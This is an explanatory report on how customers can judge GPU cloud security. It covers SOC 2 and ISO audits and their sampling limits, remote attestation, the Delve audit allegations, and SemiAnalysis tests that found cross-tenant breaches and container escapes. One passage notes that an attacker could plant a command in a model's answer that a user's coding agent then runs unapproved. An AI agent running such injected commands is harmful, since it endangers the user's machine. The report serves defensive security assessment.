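# Security evidence for GPU clouds: audits, remote attestation, formal proofs and published designs

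## What a customer has to take on trust at a GPU cloud

A GPU cloud is a company that rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. Some are very large general providers, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Others, known in the trade as neoclouds, are specialists such as CoreWeave and Lambda. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a rating by the research firm SemiAnalysis, tracked 209 providers and graded 84.

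Customers rent GPUs to train models, to process data, and to run finished models that answer users' requests, which is called inference. The customer, or tenant, has to put training data, users' prompts and the model's weights, all of them valuable, on someone else's machines. The weights are the learned numbers that are enough to run a copy of the model. In *CloakLM*, a paper on hiding weights in the memory of rented GPUs, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) worry most about inference, because a finished copy of the weights then sits in GPU memory for long periods on hardware that another company owns.

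The tenant usually cannot inspect the provider's hardware or vet the staff who maintain it and the other tenants nearby. It has to rely on evidence the provider supplies or permits, such as an auditor's report, an outside test, a signed statement from a chip, a mathematical proof about a piece of software, or published code. Judging this evidence requires knowing the parts of a GPU cloud, who might attack them, and exactly what the provider claims.

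### The layers of a GPU cloud

The innermost layer is the GPU, which has its own fast memory and firmware. The memory holds a model's weights while the model runs, and the firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls the GPU. In NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, part of a reference design for companies that build GPU clouds, each GB200 server has four GPUs and two CPUs, and a rack holds 18 of these servers.

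Programs reach the GPU through a driver, which is part of the operating system. A program often runs in a container, a package that holds the program and its files but shares the core of the operating system with every other container on the machine. A virtual machine provides fuller separation because it behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one server and keeps them apart. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, guidance for the same cloud builders, warns that containers may isolate users from one another less robustly than a hypervisor does.

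A GPU server also contains smaller computers that the tenant may never notice. The network card often has its own processor and operating system. NVIDIA calls such a card a data processing unit (DPU), and providers use it to run firewalls and route traffic outside the reach of the tenant's software. Another small computer, the baseboard management controller, monitors the hardware and controls how the server starts.

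NVIDIA's design has four separate networks. One connects tenants to storage and the rest of the data center, and another lets the provider manage the equipment. The other two, together called the backend network, connect GPUs within a rack and between racks. When a model is too big for one server, pieces of it travel over the backend network. Storage holds datasets and saved copies of models. The control plane is the software that assigns machines to tenants and starts and stops the work. NVIDIA recommends a separate control plane for each tenant.

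Good hardware at one layer does not make up for a mistake at another. In *Designing multitenant GPU infrastructure isolation across virtualization and Kubernetes platforms*, the software company Red Hat attributes most production failures in shared GPU systems to mismatches between layers. For example, a tenant may have a GPU to itself, but a badly configured scheduler may group that GPU with others from a different part of the network. Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) tested 25 providers for *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* and found insecure settings at several of these layers.

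### Renting a whole machine or sharing one

Juniper's network design guide, *EVPN/VXLAN GPU Backend Fabric*, distinguishes servers assigned to one tenant from servers whose individual GPUs are assigned to different tenants. Red Hat notes that providers can also share a single GPU among tenants, by splitting it into hardware partitions or by giving tenants turns on it. NVIDIA calls a server with several tenants "inherently less secure" than a server with one, and advises providers to use single-tenant servers where they can.

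A tenant who rents a whole server may still be running on the provider's hypervisor. According to SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* profile of CoreWeave, the company rents out servers without a hypervisor (bare metal) and relies on network segments to keep tenants apart. Its competitors Nebius and Crusoe run a virtual machine even when one tenant has the entire server, because this makes storage and network isolation easier to manage. With bare metal, the tenant no longer has to trust the hypervisor, which is a large piece of the provider's software. Nanos and colleagues report that the leading AI labs insist on bare metal.

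Tenants of bare-metal machines still depend on the provider. Lambda advertises bare-metal machines with direct access to the processor, memory, GPU and disk, but it keeps control of the DPU and the management controller. The DPU gives the server its network identity, manages its storage volumes and presents its boot disk, so even a tenant with full administrator rights over everything it sees relies on the provider for the disk it boots from.

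The DPU also has to be protected from the tenant. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation*, the manual for its BlueField cards, describes a default DPU mode that lets the server's administrator update the card's firmware or change its mode. On a rented bare-metal server the administrator is the tenant, so this default, though sensible within a single company, would let the tenant reconfigure the card that is supposed to confine them. A "zero trust" mode, which Lambda uses, blocks the server from making these changes.

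A customer also has to trust that the provider cleaned the server after the previous tenant. NVIDIA tells operators to wipe a server's memory, erase its local drives and return the firmware of every device to a known good state when it changes hands, but a new tenant has no easy way to check whether anyone did.

### Four possible attackers

The attacker most people think of first is another tenant, who needs only an account to get started. Jain and colleagues describe one malicious tenant who reaches a neighbor's server over a shared management network, and another whose GPU shares high-speed links with the victim's GPU and who may be able to read its memory over those links.

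The provider's own staff have more power and more excuses to use it. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes two systems that keep users' data apart when they share one language model, but only one is designed to protect that data from staff. The basic system, GIFT, trusts the operating system and the hypervisor, so it offers no protection against an administrator who controls them. The second, GIFT-CC, does not trust them. It assumes the attacker is a cloud administrator who collects users' data for training and may inspect the processor's memory, read GPU memory through the hardware, or chill the memory chips to preserve their contents.

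An outside intruder starts with no access rights and gains them by stealing a password or exploiting a flaw. The intruder can then do whatever the compromised account could do, so a provider has reason to limit what its employees' accounts can reach even if every employee is honest.

Last, someone may have physical access to the server, such as a technician, a thief, or an employee of the company that owns the building. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes, in which an observer reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording traffic between the processor and the GPU. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can encrypt that traffic as part of confidential computing, which processes data in a hardware-protected area whose memory the host's operator is not supposed to be able to read. But the weights in the GPU's own memory remain unencrypted and are protected by access controls instead. *Blueprint,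 Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of NVIDIA's system, places sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe its memory, outside the protection the system is meant to provide.

### Three claims that could be false

"We take security seriously" is compatible with any state of affairs, so no evidence can bear on it. A useful claim is one that a single discovery could refute. For a GPU cloud there are three that matter most:

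- Isolation: no other tenant, and no employee of the provider, can read or change this tenant's GPU memory.
- Key management: no person, the provider's staff included, can obtain a readable copy of the keys that encrypt this tenant's data.
- Incident response: if an intruder reaches this tenant's data, the provider will notice, and will tell the tenant what happened within a stated number of hours.

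AWS comes close to the first wording. In its account of Nitro, the hardware and software under its rented servers, AWS writes that there is no mechanism for any person or system to log in to those servers or access customers' memory on them, a claim that one working login would refute. AWS acknowledges that, as a result, its engineers cannot debug some rare faults in place and have to reproduce them on separate hardware. AWS (2026) adds that the restriction is part of its service terms.

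In its *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI, signed in May 2025 for bare-metal machines, CoreWeave promises that it "shall not" access the customer's data except where the law compels it. Its *Master Services Agreement* with Meta is looser and allows access that is necessary to provide the service. An engineer can test a claim that a provider "cannot" access data by examining the machine, but evidence that a provider keeps a promise not to access it would have to come from logs and from supervision of the people concerned, and most of that evidence stays inside the company.

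AWS says it designed its key service so that no one, including its own employees, can retrieve a customer's keys in plaintext. This is close to the claim above, but "designed so that" is slightly weaker than "no one can", and someone who cannot copy a key might still get the service to use it. CoreWeave lets customers manage their own keys for one storage product and notes that encryption and responsibilities differ between products, so a customer has to ask about each product it uses.

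Incident response is the hardest of the three to check from outside. Both CoreWeave contracts require the company to notify the customer of a security incident, but the deadline is blacked out in both public copies. OpenAI and Meta know the deadline and could hold CoreWeave to it. The contract with Meta also forbids CoreWeave to tell any third party about an incident without Meta's written approval, unless the law requires it. If other contracts have similar clauses, a lack of public incident reports is poor evidence that a GPU cloud has had no incidents.

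### Hashes, signatures and certificate chains

Much of the technical evidence relies on three tools from cryptography. The first is a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string called a hash. The common hash function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, changing one character produces a completely different one, and nobody has found a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two people can therefore check whether they have the same firmware by comparing hashes.

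A digital signature lets anyone check which private key was used to sign a file and whether the file has changed since. The signer keeps the private key secret, publishes a matching public key, and computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature. A valid signature does not show whether the software is any good or whether a thief has copied the private key.

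Whoever checks a signature also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The key that signed the certificate may need a certificate of its own, and so on up the chain to a root key, which the checker accepts without further proof. For a GPU that signs statements about its own firmware, the root key belongs to the manufacturer. The checker still has to trust someone, but the chain shifts that trust to a party that more people can watch.

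NVIDIA recommends that servers start with secure boot, in which each piece of software checks the signature on the next before running it. Measured boot also stores a hash of each piece, called a measurement, in a dedicated security chip. A measurement doesn't block bad software by itself, but it can help detect it later. If someone steals a signing key and loads bad software with a valid signature, comparing its measurements with those of the approved software can reveal the change.

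### Two meanings of "attestation"

That later comparison is called *attestation*, a word with a second meaning in auditing. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists both meanings. In one, hardware signs a set of stored measurements, and a requester checks the signature and the measurements. In the other, somebody issues a statement that a thing has met specified requirements.

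The IETF, which sets the internet's technical standards, describes attestation in the hardware sense in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. A machine produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks that evidence against a policy, and a distant party uses the result to decide whether to trust the machine. In the auditing sense, an attestation statement does not by itself give any contractual or legal guarantee, according to the vocabulary of the IEC, an international standards body for electrical technology.

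The hardware and audit meanings of "attestation" are easy to confuse. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a short guide, begins with protected areas in hardware and then defines attestation as assurance about such things as an AI model's performance and fairness, useful for annual reviews and regulatory reports. A provider that calls its service "attested" could mean that a chip signed its firmware measurements within the last minute or that an accountant signed a letter months ago. Calling the hardware's signed statement "remote attestation" and the written opinion of an accountant or certifier an "audit report" avoids the confusion.

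### Four questions for any piece of evidence

A customer can ask the same questions of an accountant's letter and a mathematical proof: what exactly someone examined and when, who did the work and who paid for it, and whether an outsider can repeat the check. The evidence often covers less than its headline suggests.

*Public Report* (Redford, 2023) introduces a review of the architecture of AWS's Nitro System by the security firm NCC Group. The review focused on specific claims about the system's administrative interfaces, including, in AWS's summary, that no AWS employee can deploy code directly onto the servers. It examined the design, and an individual server could depart from that design. NCC Group did the work in the last quarter of 2022 and the report came out in May 2023, so it cannot cover anything AWS has changed since. AWS commissioned the review, which is normal and no reason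 to dismiss the findings, but it means that AWS chose the reviewer and had a say in the scope. Anyone can download the report, but an outsider would need the access to the design that AWS gave NCC Group to repeat the review.

Customers can sometimes run their own checks, and then the answer to the fourth question depends on what they may publish. The OpenAI contract anticipates that OpenAI will test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses. OpenAI must give CoreWeave the results, which become CoreWeave's confidential information, or that of both companies where the equipment follows OpenAI's specifications. The contract also commits CoreWeave to security standards set out in an exhibit, but the public filing includes only the exhibit's title.

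## SOC 2 and ISO certificates held by GPU clouds

Few customers can negotiate a security exhibit as OpenAI did. Most get standard documents, typically a SOC 2 report and often an ISO 27001 certificate. Each is issued by an outside auditor that the provider hires. The auditor can examine records that customers never see, such as staff access lists and internal incident reports. But auditors may have examined quite different things at two providers that display the same badge.

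### How a SOC 2 examination works

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). SOC 2 reports cover companies that handle other companies' data, and only a licensed accountant may sign one. The auditor examines the company's controls, which are the procedures and mechanisms it uses to prevent or catch problems, such as requiring a manager to approve every engineer's access to the production servers.

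The provider's management writes a description of its system and the controls it relies on, and the auditor then gives an opinion on both. According to EY (2022), the reader should be able to judge whether the controls address the risks to the provider's "service commitments and system requirements". The provider chose those commitments, and according to Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019), management has had to disclose the main ones in its description since the end of 2018, as well as system incidents.

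In a SOC 2 report, an auditor assesses a provider largely against its own promises. If a GPU cloud has never promised to keep its engineers out of tenants' GPU memory, it could get a clean report even though a dozen engineers have that access, as long as managers approved each of them and the company revokes access when people leave. The report is useful evidence of how the company manages access, but it doesn't show that no employee can read a tenant's memory.

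The auditor judges the controls against up to five sets of criteria: security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system processes data completely and correctly), confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The 5 SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria Explained*, and adding the others costs more. For example, the cover of the report on the platform of OneTrust (2025), a company that sells privacy software, lists only security, availability and confidentiality. A tenant mainly worried about model weights would want the cover to list confidentiality as well as security.

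### Observation periods and samples

For a SOC 2 Type I report, the auditor checks that a company's controls exist and are soundly designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period of time. Runpod, a GPU cloud, says this period is usually six to twelve months, and its own first period lasted six. *Vast.ai Achieves SOC 2 Type II Certification* (2025) describes a three-month first period for Vast.ai, a marketplace for rented GPUs, followed by a move to a twelve-month cycle.

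Three months is a legitimate period for a first report, and Vast.ai was open about it. But the report covered only that quarter, so staff may not have carried out annual controls during it. The report also doesn't cover the time between the end of the period and the day a customer reads it. Providers often fill this gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states, without an auditor's opinion, that nothing important has changed. Runpod lists one for 2026 among its documents.

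Within the period, auditors usually test a sample of cases, and the arithmetic of small samples is unforgiving. Suppose that a provider hands 1,000 servers from one tenant to another during the period. Its rule is to wipe every server first, but staff forgot 20 times, which is 2% of cases. The auditor picks 25 handovers at random. Each pick has about a 98% chance of landing on a server that staff did wipe, so the chance that all 25 look fine is

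0.98^25 ≈ 0.60.

An honest and competent auditor would therefore find nothing wrong three times out of five, even though 20 tenants received a server that might still have held someone else's data. With 95% confidence, 25 clean results rule out only failure rates above about 11%. The auditor would need to check roughly 140 handovers to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 20 failures.

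Whether sampling is adequate depends on the control. If managers forget to sign off 2% of routine software changes, the provider is probably still well run, and a sample of 25 is a reasonable way to tell it apart from a provider where they forget half. Sampling is less suited to checking isolation, because it can show that a provider generally wipes its servers but not that it never missed one, and one unwiped server is enough to expose a tenant's weights.

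Sample sizes vary, so a customer has to ask about them. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published by the AICPA in February 2026, advises companies to ask an accounting firm about its sampling before hiring it. Runpod describes a more thorough Type II audit, in which the auditors scrutinize every code deployment and every security incident. It presents these as generalized examples of what auditors might do, so only the audit report can show how many cases they examined.

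If the auditor finds a failure, the report lists it as an exception. Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide for accountants, lists cause, frequency and severity among the factors auditors use to weigh an exception. A few exceptions don't necessarily change the overall opinion, so a customer who reads only the opinion on the first pages can miss a failed test relevant to its own data.

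### Whose machines did the auditor examine?

Many GPU clouds rent space, or whole servers, from other companies. Schneider Downs' *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports* describes two ways a SOC 2 report can treat these subcontractors. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the subcontractor's relevant controls. Under the carve-out method, the provider's description names the subcontracted services and the kinds of controls it expects the subcontractor to have, but the auditor does not examine those controls.

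A provider's controls may work only if its customers do certain things themselves. The SOC 2 report lists these as "complementary user entity controls", which Open Exam Prep defines as controls the provider assumes its customers will put in place. Spheron, a competitor that has compared the certificates of several GPU clouds, says that Voltage Park secures the data center, the network and the control plane, while the customer secures the operating system, the data and the user accounts. An intruder could therefore get in through a customer's badly configured operating system without breaking any of Voltage Park's controls.

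On Vast.ai, the certificates that cover a machine can depend on who hosts it. Vast.ai calls itself a "distributed peer-to-peer platform", and its machines belong to many hosts. An older Vast.ai page, *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, written while the company was still working towards its Type I report, divides these hosts into two tiers. Vast.ai had tested the "verified hosts" by hand for reliability and recommended them for general computing. The data-center partners, which customers could select by ticking a "Secure Cloud" box, had to hold at least an ISO 27001 certificate and sign a data processing agreement.

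On both tiers, Vast.ai kept tenants apart with Docker containers, which do little to protect a tenant from the machine's owner. Vast.ai instead argued on the page that hosts have little incentive to look at customers' data, because they need time to earn verified status, would risk their reputation, and would have trouble finding the valuable datasets. This argument is quite good for a student training an image classifier, but much weaker for a tenant whose model weights are worth millions of dollars. The 2025 announcement describes the Type II audit as covering Vast.ai's "platform infrastructure", and such an audit is unlikely to reveal whether a particular host has copied a tenant's files.

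Runpod also has two tiers, Secure Cloud and Community Cloud. The third-party data centers under Secure Cloud hold their own SOC 2 Type II reports, and Runpod's *Partner requirements* extended a set of compliance rules to existing Secure Cloud partners from April 2025. Community Cloud uses outside hosts, and Spheron states that the certifications do not apply to it. Runpod's own note on scope mentions only Secure Cloud, which is consistent with Spheron's statement but does not confirm it. Runpod later stopped accepting new community hosts, partly because customers increasingly wanted certified infrastructure, according to Plushcap's *An update on the Community Cloud hosting application process*, a summary of a Runpod blog post. Runpod warns that coverage can vary by workload, region, provider and type of deployment.

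Outsiders can rarely check the contents of a SOC 2 report, because its readership is restricted. The auditor addresses it to people who know enough about the provider's system to understand it, such as existing customers. Runpod sends its report only to those who sign a non-disclosure agreement. The restriction is sensible, because a detailed list of controls and failed tests would help an attacker. But it also prevents researchers from comparing providers' reports publicly, as they can with many smart contract audits. A SOC 3 report is a public summary of the same kind of examination, but it leaves out the tests and their results. Runpod has one, and Vast.ai had requested one by August 2025.

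### ISO 27001 and the narrower schemes

ISO 27001 is an international standard for how a company manages information security. A certificate means that an accredited body has audited the company's management system, which covers how it identifies risks, chooses controls, assigns responsibility for them and checks that they work. In announcing its own certificate, Runpod points out that the standard does not certify products or individual services.

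Runpod's certificate runs from August 27, 2026 to August 26, 2029, with a surveillance audit every year. The auditors examined areas including access control, cryptography, incident response and supplier supervision, and reported no findings. Runpod operates in 31 regions, using other companies' data centers. The certificate covers how Runpod selects and monitors those companies, but not their buildings. It also refers to a Statement of Applicability, in which a company lists the controls it has adopted from the standard and justifies leaving out the rest. A customer with a specific concern, such as encryption keys, would learn more from that document than from the certificate, although hardware for storing keys has separate certifications.

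A SOC 2 Type II report usually contains more evidence than an ISO certificate because it shows the individual tests, but the certificate is more widely recognized. Runpod reports that many buyers in Europe, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region do not recognize SOC 2, and that before it was certified, some of them ended their evaluations without reaching the technical questions. It also tells customers that their own auditors will ask about suppliers, and that a certified supplier becomes "a documented line item rather than an open question". The customer's auditor may then be relying on Runpod's auditor, who in turn accepted the data center's certificate, so possibly none of the auditors inspected the server.

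ISO 42001, published in 2023, is one of four other schemes that appear in GPU clouds' marketing or buyers' requirements. It applies the management-system approach to the risks of developing and using AI. It may matter for a provider that also offers finished models, but it adds little evidence about whether one tenant can reach another's GPU memory.

The C5 catalogue, from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, is closer to SOC 2 in that an auditor reports on controls either at one date or over a period. It adds a fixed set of criteria written for clouds, so the provider has less freedom to choose what it is measured against. The provider must also disclose where it processes data and how it handles government requests for access.

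The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, runs a public registry called STAR. At the first level, a provider assesses itself by answering a questionnaire. The public can read these answers, unlike most SOC 2 reports. At the second level, an outside auditor checks the provider against the alliance's cloud controls, often together with an ISO 27001 or SOC 2 audit.

FedRAMP is the US government's program for approving cloud services for federal agencies. Its 20x version, begun in 2025, replaces much of the paperwork with machine-readable evidence that the provider's systems generate automatically.

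### Software that gathers the evidence

Like FedRAMP, private companies have moved toward automated evidence collection. A provider can buy software that connects to its systems, collects evidence continuously and shows each control's status on a dashboard, instead of sending an auditor dozens of screenshots.

This can solve the sampling problem for some controls. If every server wipe is logged, the software can check all 1,000 handovers against the log and flag the 20 missing wipes, perhaps on the same day. A yearly audit that samples 25 handovers would probably miss all 20, and even if the sample included one, the auditor would find it months later.

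The monitoring software still depends on what the provider's systems report. A wiping script that fails halfway but records a success shows as successful on the dashboard. An administrator who can edit the log can remove the evidence, and a control that nobody connected to the software does not appear. Monitoring therefore makes carelessness much easier to catch, but it helps little against a provider, or an intruder with administrator rights, who wants to mislead.

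The companies that sell the software have also changed the market for audits. Most of them are not accounting firms and cannot sign a SOC 2 report, so some have built networks of accountants and refer customers to them. Grant Thornton's *What businesses need to know about SOC 2 developments* warns of a "self-review threat" when an accounting firm does business with a tool vendor and bases its examination on the tool's output. The firm may in effect be approving its partner's work.

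The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) lists contract terms that could compromise an auditor, such as those letting a vendor set the audit's fee or deadline, sit in on the auditor's discussions with the client, or charge the auditor for access to evidence. An auditor who gets most of their clients from one vendor also has a reason not to disappoint it. Under the AICPA's code of conduct, an auditor who cannot reduce such threats to an acceptable level must decline the work.

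### The allegations against Delve

Delve, a start-up, sold software that promised to get companies through SOC 2 and similar examinations quickly. In March 2026, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous author who claimed to work for one of Delve's customers, accused the company in *Delve* of supplying fabricated evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the accounting firms merely signed them. The allegations drew on a leaked spreadsheet and leaked reports, and included the claim, relayed by Corporate Compliance Insights, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

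Delve denied this in *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that it does not issue reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and sign the final version, and that its pre-written minutes and policies are templates for customers to correct. It added that reports resemble one another when companies adopt the same standard controls. In a second reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, chief executive Kaushik admitted that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said the company was removing some audit firms from its network and offering free repeat audits to all active customers. He also described the leak as a targeted cyberattack and the posts as a smear campaign built partly on fabricated claims.

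The central charge of fabrication against Delve remains an allegation, but some of what followed is not in dispute. The start-up investor Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, as The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported. The dictation company Wispr Flow, a Delve customer, announced in *Our path to a new, independent audit* that it had replaced Delve and hired a different auditor. The AICPA has said in a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, but it has not named the vendor or reported any findings there.

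Both sides, Delve included, say that Delve gave customers a draft of the report and templates for much of the evidence. They disagree about what the auditors did next, particularly whether they did any testing themselves. A customer who receives a SOC 2 report would struggle to tell, because reports on real and invented tests can contain the same sentences.

The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new instructions for peer review, the system in which accounting firms inspect one another's work. According to the instructions, looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer who sees signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, may pull several files, often about five, from different partners of the firm and compare them. If the firm has used identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients,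 the work does not meet professional standards. This partly answers Delve's point about templates, because even companies that reasonably have the same list of controls are unlikely to have exactly the same risks.

### The auditors' defense

Accountants who perform SOC 2 examinations argue that the scandal, if it is one, concerns people who did not perform them at all. Amy Pawlicki, a vice president of the AICPA, makes this case in *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026). She stresses that SOC 2 is an examination, not a certification, although Runpod and Vast.ai both call theirs certifications. She explains that the auditor must reach the same level of assurance as in an audit of a company's accounts and is subject to licensing, independence rules and peer review. She also agrees that most SOC 2 reports are done properly.

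Established firms have a commercial interest in this argument, since the cheap competitors are taking their business. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, acknowledges in the February article that there are "intense fee pressures" on mid-sized companies. Still, the defense has merit, because a real examination makes a young company write down who has access to what and produce months of records for a skeptical outsider. Linton argues that companies that care about security treat an auditor's findings as a chance to improve. A GPU cloud that has never had such an examination is probably riskier than one that has.

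However, "the same level of assurance" describes how sure the auditor is of the opinion, which may be about modest controls. An auditor can be very confident that a provider reviews its access lists every quarter, but that confidence does not extend to whether a skilled attacker could escape from a container, which the examination may not have covered.

### Naming the attacker

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 do not specify how capable an attacker the provider must withstand. A company can pass both with defenses that would stop an unskilled attacker but not an intelligence agency, and a reader could not easily tell this from the documents. This is a serious omission for anyone deciding where to put the weights of an expensive model.

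RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a company should be able to stop. A company at the first level can probably stop amateurs, and one at the second can probably stop professionals looking for easy targets. The third level adds criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. The fourth is meant to withstand routine operations by leading state agencies, and the fifth is meant to withstand operations to which the most capable states give top priority. RAND recommends measures for reaching each level, and its general advice includes reducing the number of people who can access the weights and using confidential computing while a model runs.

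A provider's claim to meet RAND's third level would be much more useful than a claim of SOC 2 compliance, because a successful theft by a lone employee would count against it. But the levels cover the theft of model weights, not of users' prompts or training data. RAND wrote them mainly for model developers, who may keep their weights on rented servers. Those developers cannot reach a high level unless the GPU cloud provides some of the required protections, and the levels have no accredited examiners who could inspect the cloud.

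## Security tests of 25 GPU clouds by SemiAnalysis in 2026

A customer who rents a cluster, a group of servers networked to work together, can check some things that an audit may not have covered. Nanos and colleagues at SemiAnalysis ran such checks from April to July 2026 on 32 clusters from 25 providers, while preparing version 3.0 of the ClusterMAX rating. They mostly logged in as ordinary tenants and looked at what they could reach, and at several providers they could reach other tenants. They published the security findings on August 30, before the rating itself.

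### How the tests worked

The team looked only for known problems. It compared the software on each cluster with the oldest versions that vendors consider safe and checked the settings meant to keep tenants apart. Some of the flaws had been public for more than three years. The team also interviewed providers and their customers about parts of the system that tenants cannot see.

A provider that failed these tests was therefore exposed to attackers who knew only about published flaws. Passing them is weaker evidence, because a capable attacker might find an unpublished flaw.

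Providers had 90 days to fix a problem before the team would disclose it. No deadline expired, because in every case the provider confirmed a fix in writing or the team verified one. When a provider was slow or confrontational, the team told that provider's investors and its current and prospective customers. The article names almost none of the failing providers, so a customer can't look up their own provider.

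Customers can repeat some of the checks themselves, which is rarely possible with a SOC 2 report. SemiAnalysis offers a free program that compares a rented machine with a list of minimum safe versions that is updated daily. The program covers only a small part of what the team tested.

### A takeover from one tenant to another

Nanos and colleagues call a design bad if a single mistake can expose one tenant's data to another. Their worst case began with a shared control plane. The provider used Kubernetes, which runs containers across many servers, with vCluster, an open-source product that gave each tenant what looked like a private control plane. The tenants' containers still ran on the same servers, and the tenants shared core components underneath.

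The testers could see, from their own account, the names of other tenants' workspaces and details of the physical machines. They then found that the cluster's software was more than two years out of date and that the rules meant to block traffic between tenants were not working. The program that manages containers on each server was also reachable from the public internet.

Together these mistakes offered three possible routes into another tenant's work. The testers built an attack using one of them in an afternoon. The provider gave them a second account to use as the victim, and they ran their own commands in it from their first account. For that provider, this refutes the claim that no other tenant can read or change a tenant's data. The fix mostly involved upgrading vCluster and following its instructions, but it took a few months of reminders, which must have come close to the 90-day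 limit.

One of the real tenants on those servers sold access to open AI models, partly through OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many model providers. The tenant's users had probably never heard of the GPU cloud it ran on. An attacker on those servers could have read their prompts and perhaps altered the models' answers. If a user's coding agent ran commands without asking for approval, a command planted in an answer could have run on the user's computer.

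### A monitoring key that could read everyone's data

Another provider gave the testers a dashboard for monitoring their four servers. The dashboard also showed someone else's machine. The testers reported this, then found that the key their dashboard used to fetch data could read every tenant's logs and measurements, even though the dashboards separated tenants on screen.

Those tenants included banks, telecom companies, research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The testers could see how busy each tenant's GPUs were, the names of some projects, how many requests models were answering, and who resellers' customers were. The testers do not list weights or prompts among the exposed data. The provider fixed the problem within a week.

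Finding the fault required testing what the key could do. An auditor who only compared two tenants' dashboards might well have missed it.

### Partitions on the backend network

Many GPU clusters connect their servers with InfiniBand, a fast type of network. InfiniBand separates tenants with partitions, and machines can normally communicate only within a shared partition. A default partition can include every machine. NVIDIA tells operators to give each tenant a separate partition and to make tenants' machines only "limited" members of the default one, so that they cannot communicate with one another through it.

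At one provider, the testers had their own partition, but the default partition was still active. The provider had also not properly set a key that protects the network's directory. A standard query returned 532 hostnames and endpoints, including those of other customers' machines, and the testers stopped there.

At another provider, the testers' machines were full members of the default partition and could see 80 machines across the network, but the testers' own four servers could not reach one another in a basic connection test. The provider said it had rushed to hand over the cluster before it finished the setup. It also held a single key that would have given an employee or thief administrator access to every server in the cluster.

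An attacker who sees a machine's name learns where the neighbors are. This is far less serious than reading the machine's memory, but it shows that a boundary the tenant relied on is missing. Oracle, which rents out bare-metal clusters on InfiniBand, writes that securing them against tenants with administrator rights required controls that "InfiniBand wasn’t built to provide out of the box". NVIDIA now offers ready-made security profiles that set the partitions and keys automatically and keep checking them, which could catch a mistake made between audits.

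### Network cards, containers and a second layer

The testers also checked whether tenants could reach the DPU, the network card's own processor. After checking only a handful of providers, they found at least one server where tenants could, but they do not report using this access. If a tenant tampered with the card, reinstalling the server's operating system would not remove the changes, because the card stores its own software.

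Container failures were more widespread. In 2025 the security company Wiz publicized NVIDIAscape, a flaw in the NVIDIA software that gives containers access to GPUs. The flaw lets a malicious container take control of its host machine. NVIDIA had released a fix, but several providers still had not installed it in 2026, and the testers escaped from their containers.

At these providers, the testers ended up in a virtual machine. They would have had to break out of that too to reach another tenant, and they did not try. The virtual machine therefore limited what the testers could do with this one flaw, but the test does not show how well it would have withstood a second attack. Nanos and colleagues report breaking out of virtual machines in other tests, and they consider virtual machines alone a risky way to separate tenants, though less risky than containers alone.

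How much a second layer helps depends on whether the two layers tend to fail together. Suppose one provider in ten has an exploitable container flaw at any given time, and one in ten has an exploitable hypervisor flaw. If the flaws were unrelated, one provider in a hundred would have both. But a provider that is slow to patch one kind of flaw is probably slow to patch the other, so the true figure would be higher.

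Only a handful of the providers tracked security bulletins automatically, and most of the rest patched on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. In one comparison of four components, an unnamed provider had outdated versions of all four. Azure passed on all four, but its NVIDIA driver was too old in an environment the team tested. An outdated version is weaker evidence of poor security than a successful escape, because the published flaw may be hard to exploit on that system.

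### What the rating does with certificates

Nanos, Harshe and Kruse (2026) published the full rating, *ClusterMAX 3.0*, on September 23. They reviewed 77 of the 323 providers they track and gave 19 a medal, from Platinum to Bronze. Security is one of ten categories, which also include price, storage and reliability, so a medal does not measure security alone.

Certificates are a minimum requirement in the rating. SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works*, which describes the tiers of the previous versions, lists a missing SOC 2 or ISO 27001 as a critical fault, along with offering only older GPUs. Such faults can leave a provider "Underperforming", the tier below Bronze at the time, but a provider could rise quickly by fixing them.

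vCluster's *ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide* reproduces the criteria, in which SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and penetration testing (hiring people to attempt a break-in) sit in a separate group from network partitions and container software. A certificate therefore doesn't make up for a badly partitioned network. For comparison, NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*, a list of requirements for its cloud partners, accepts the weaker SOC 2 Type I but insists that the report cover confidentiality.

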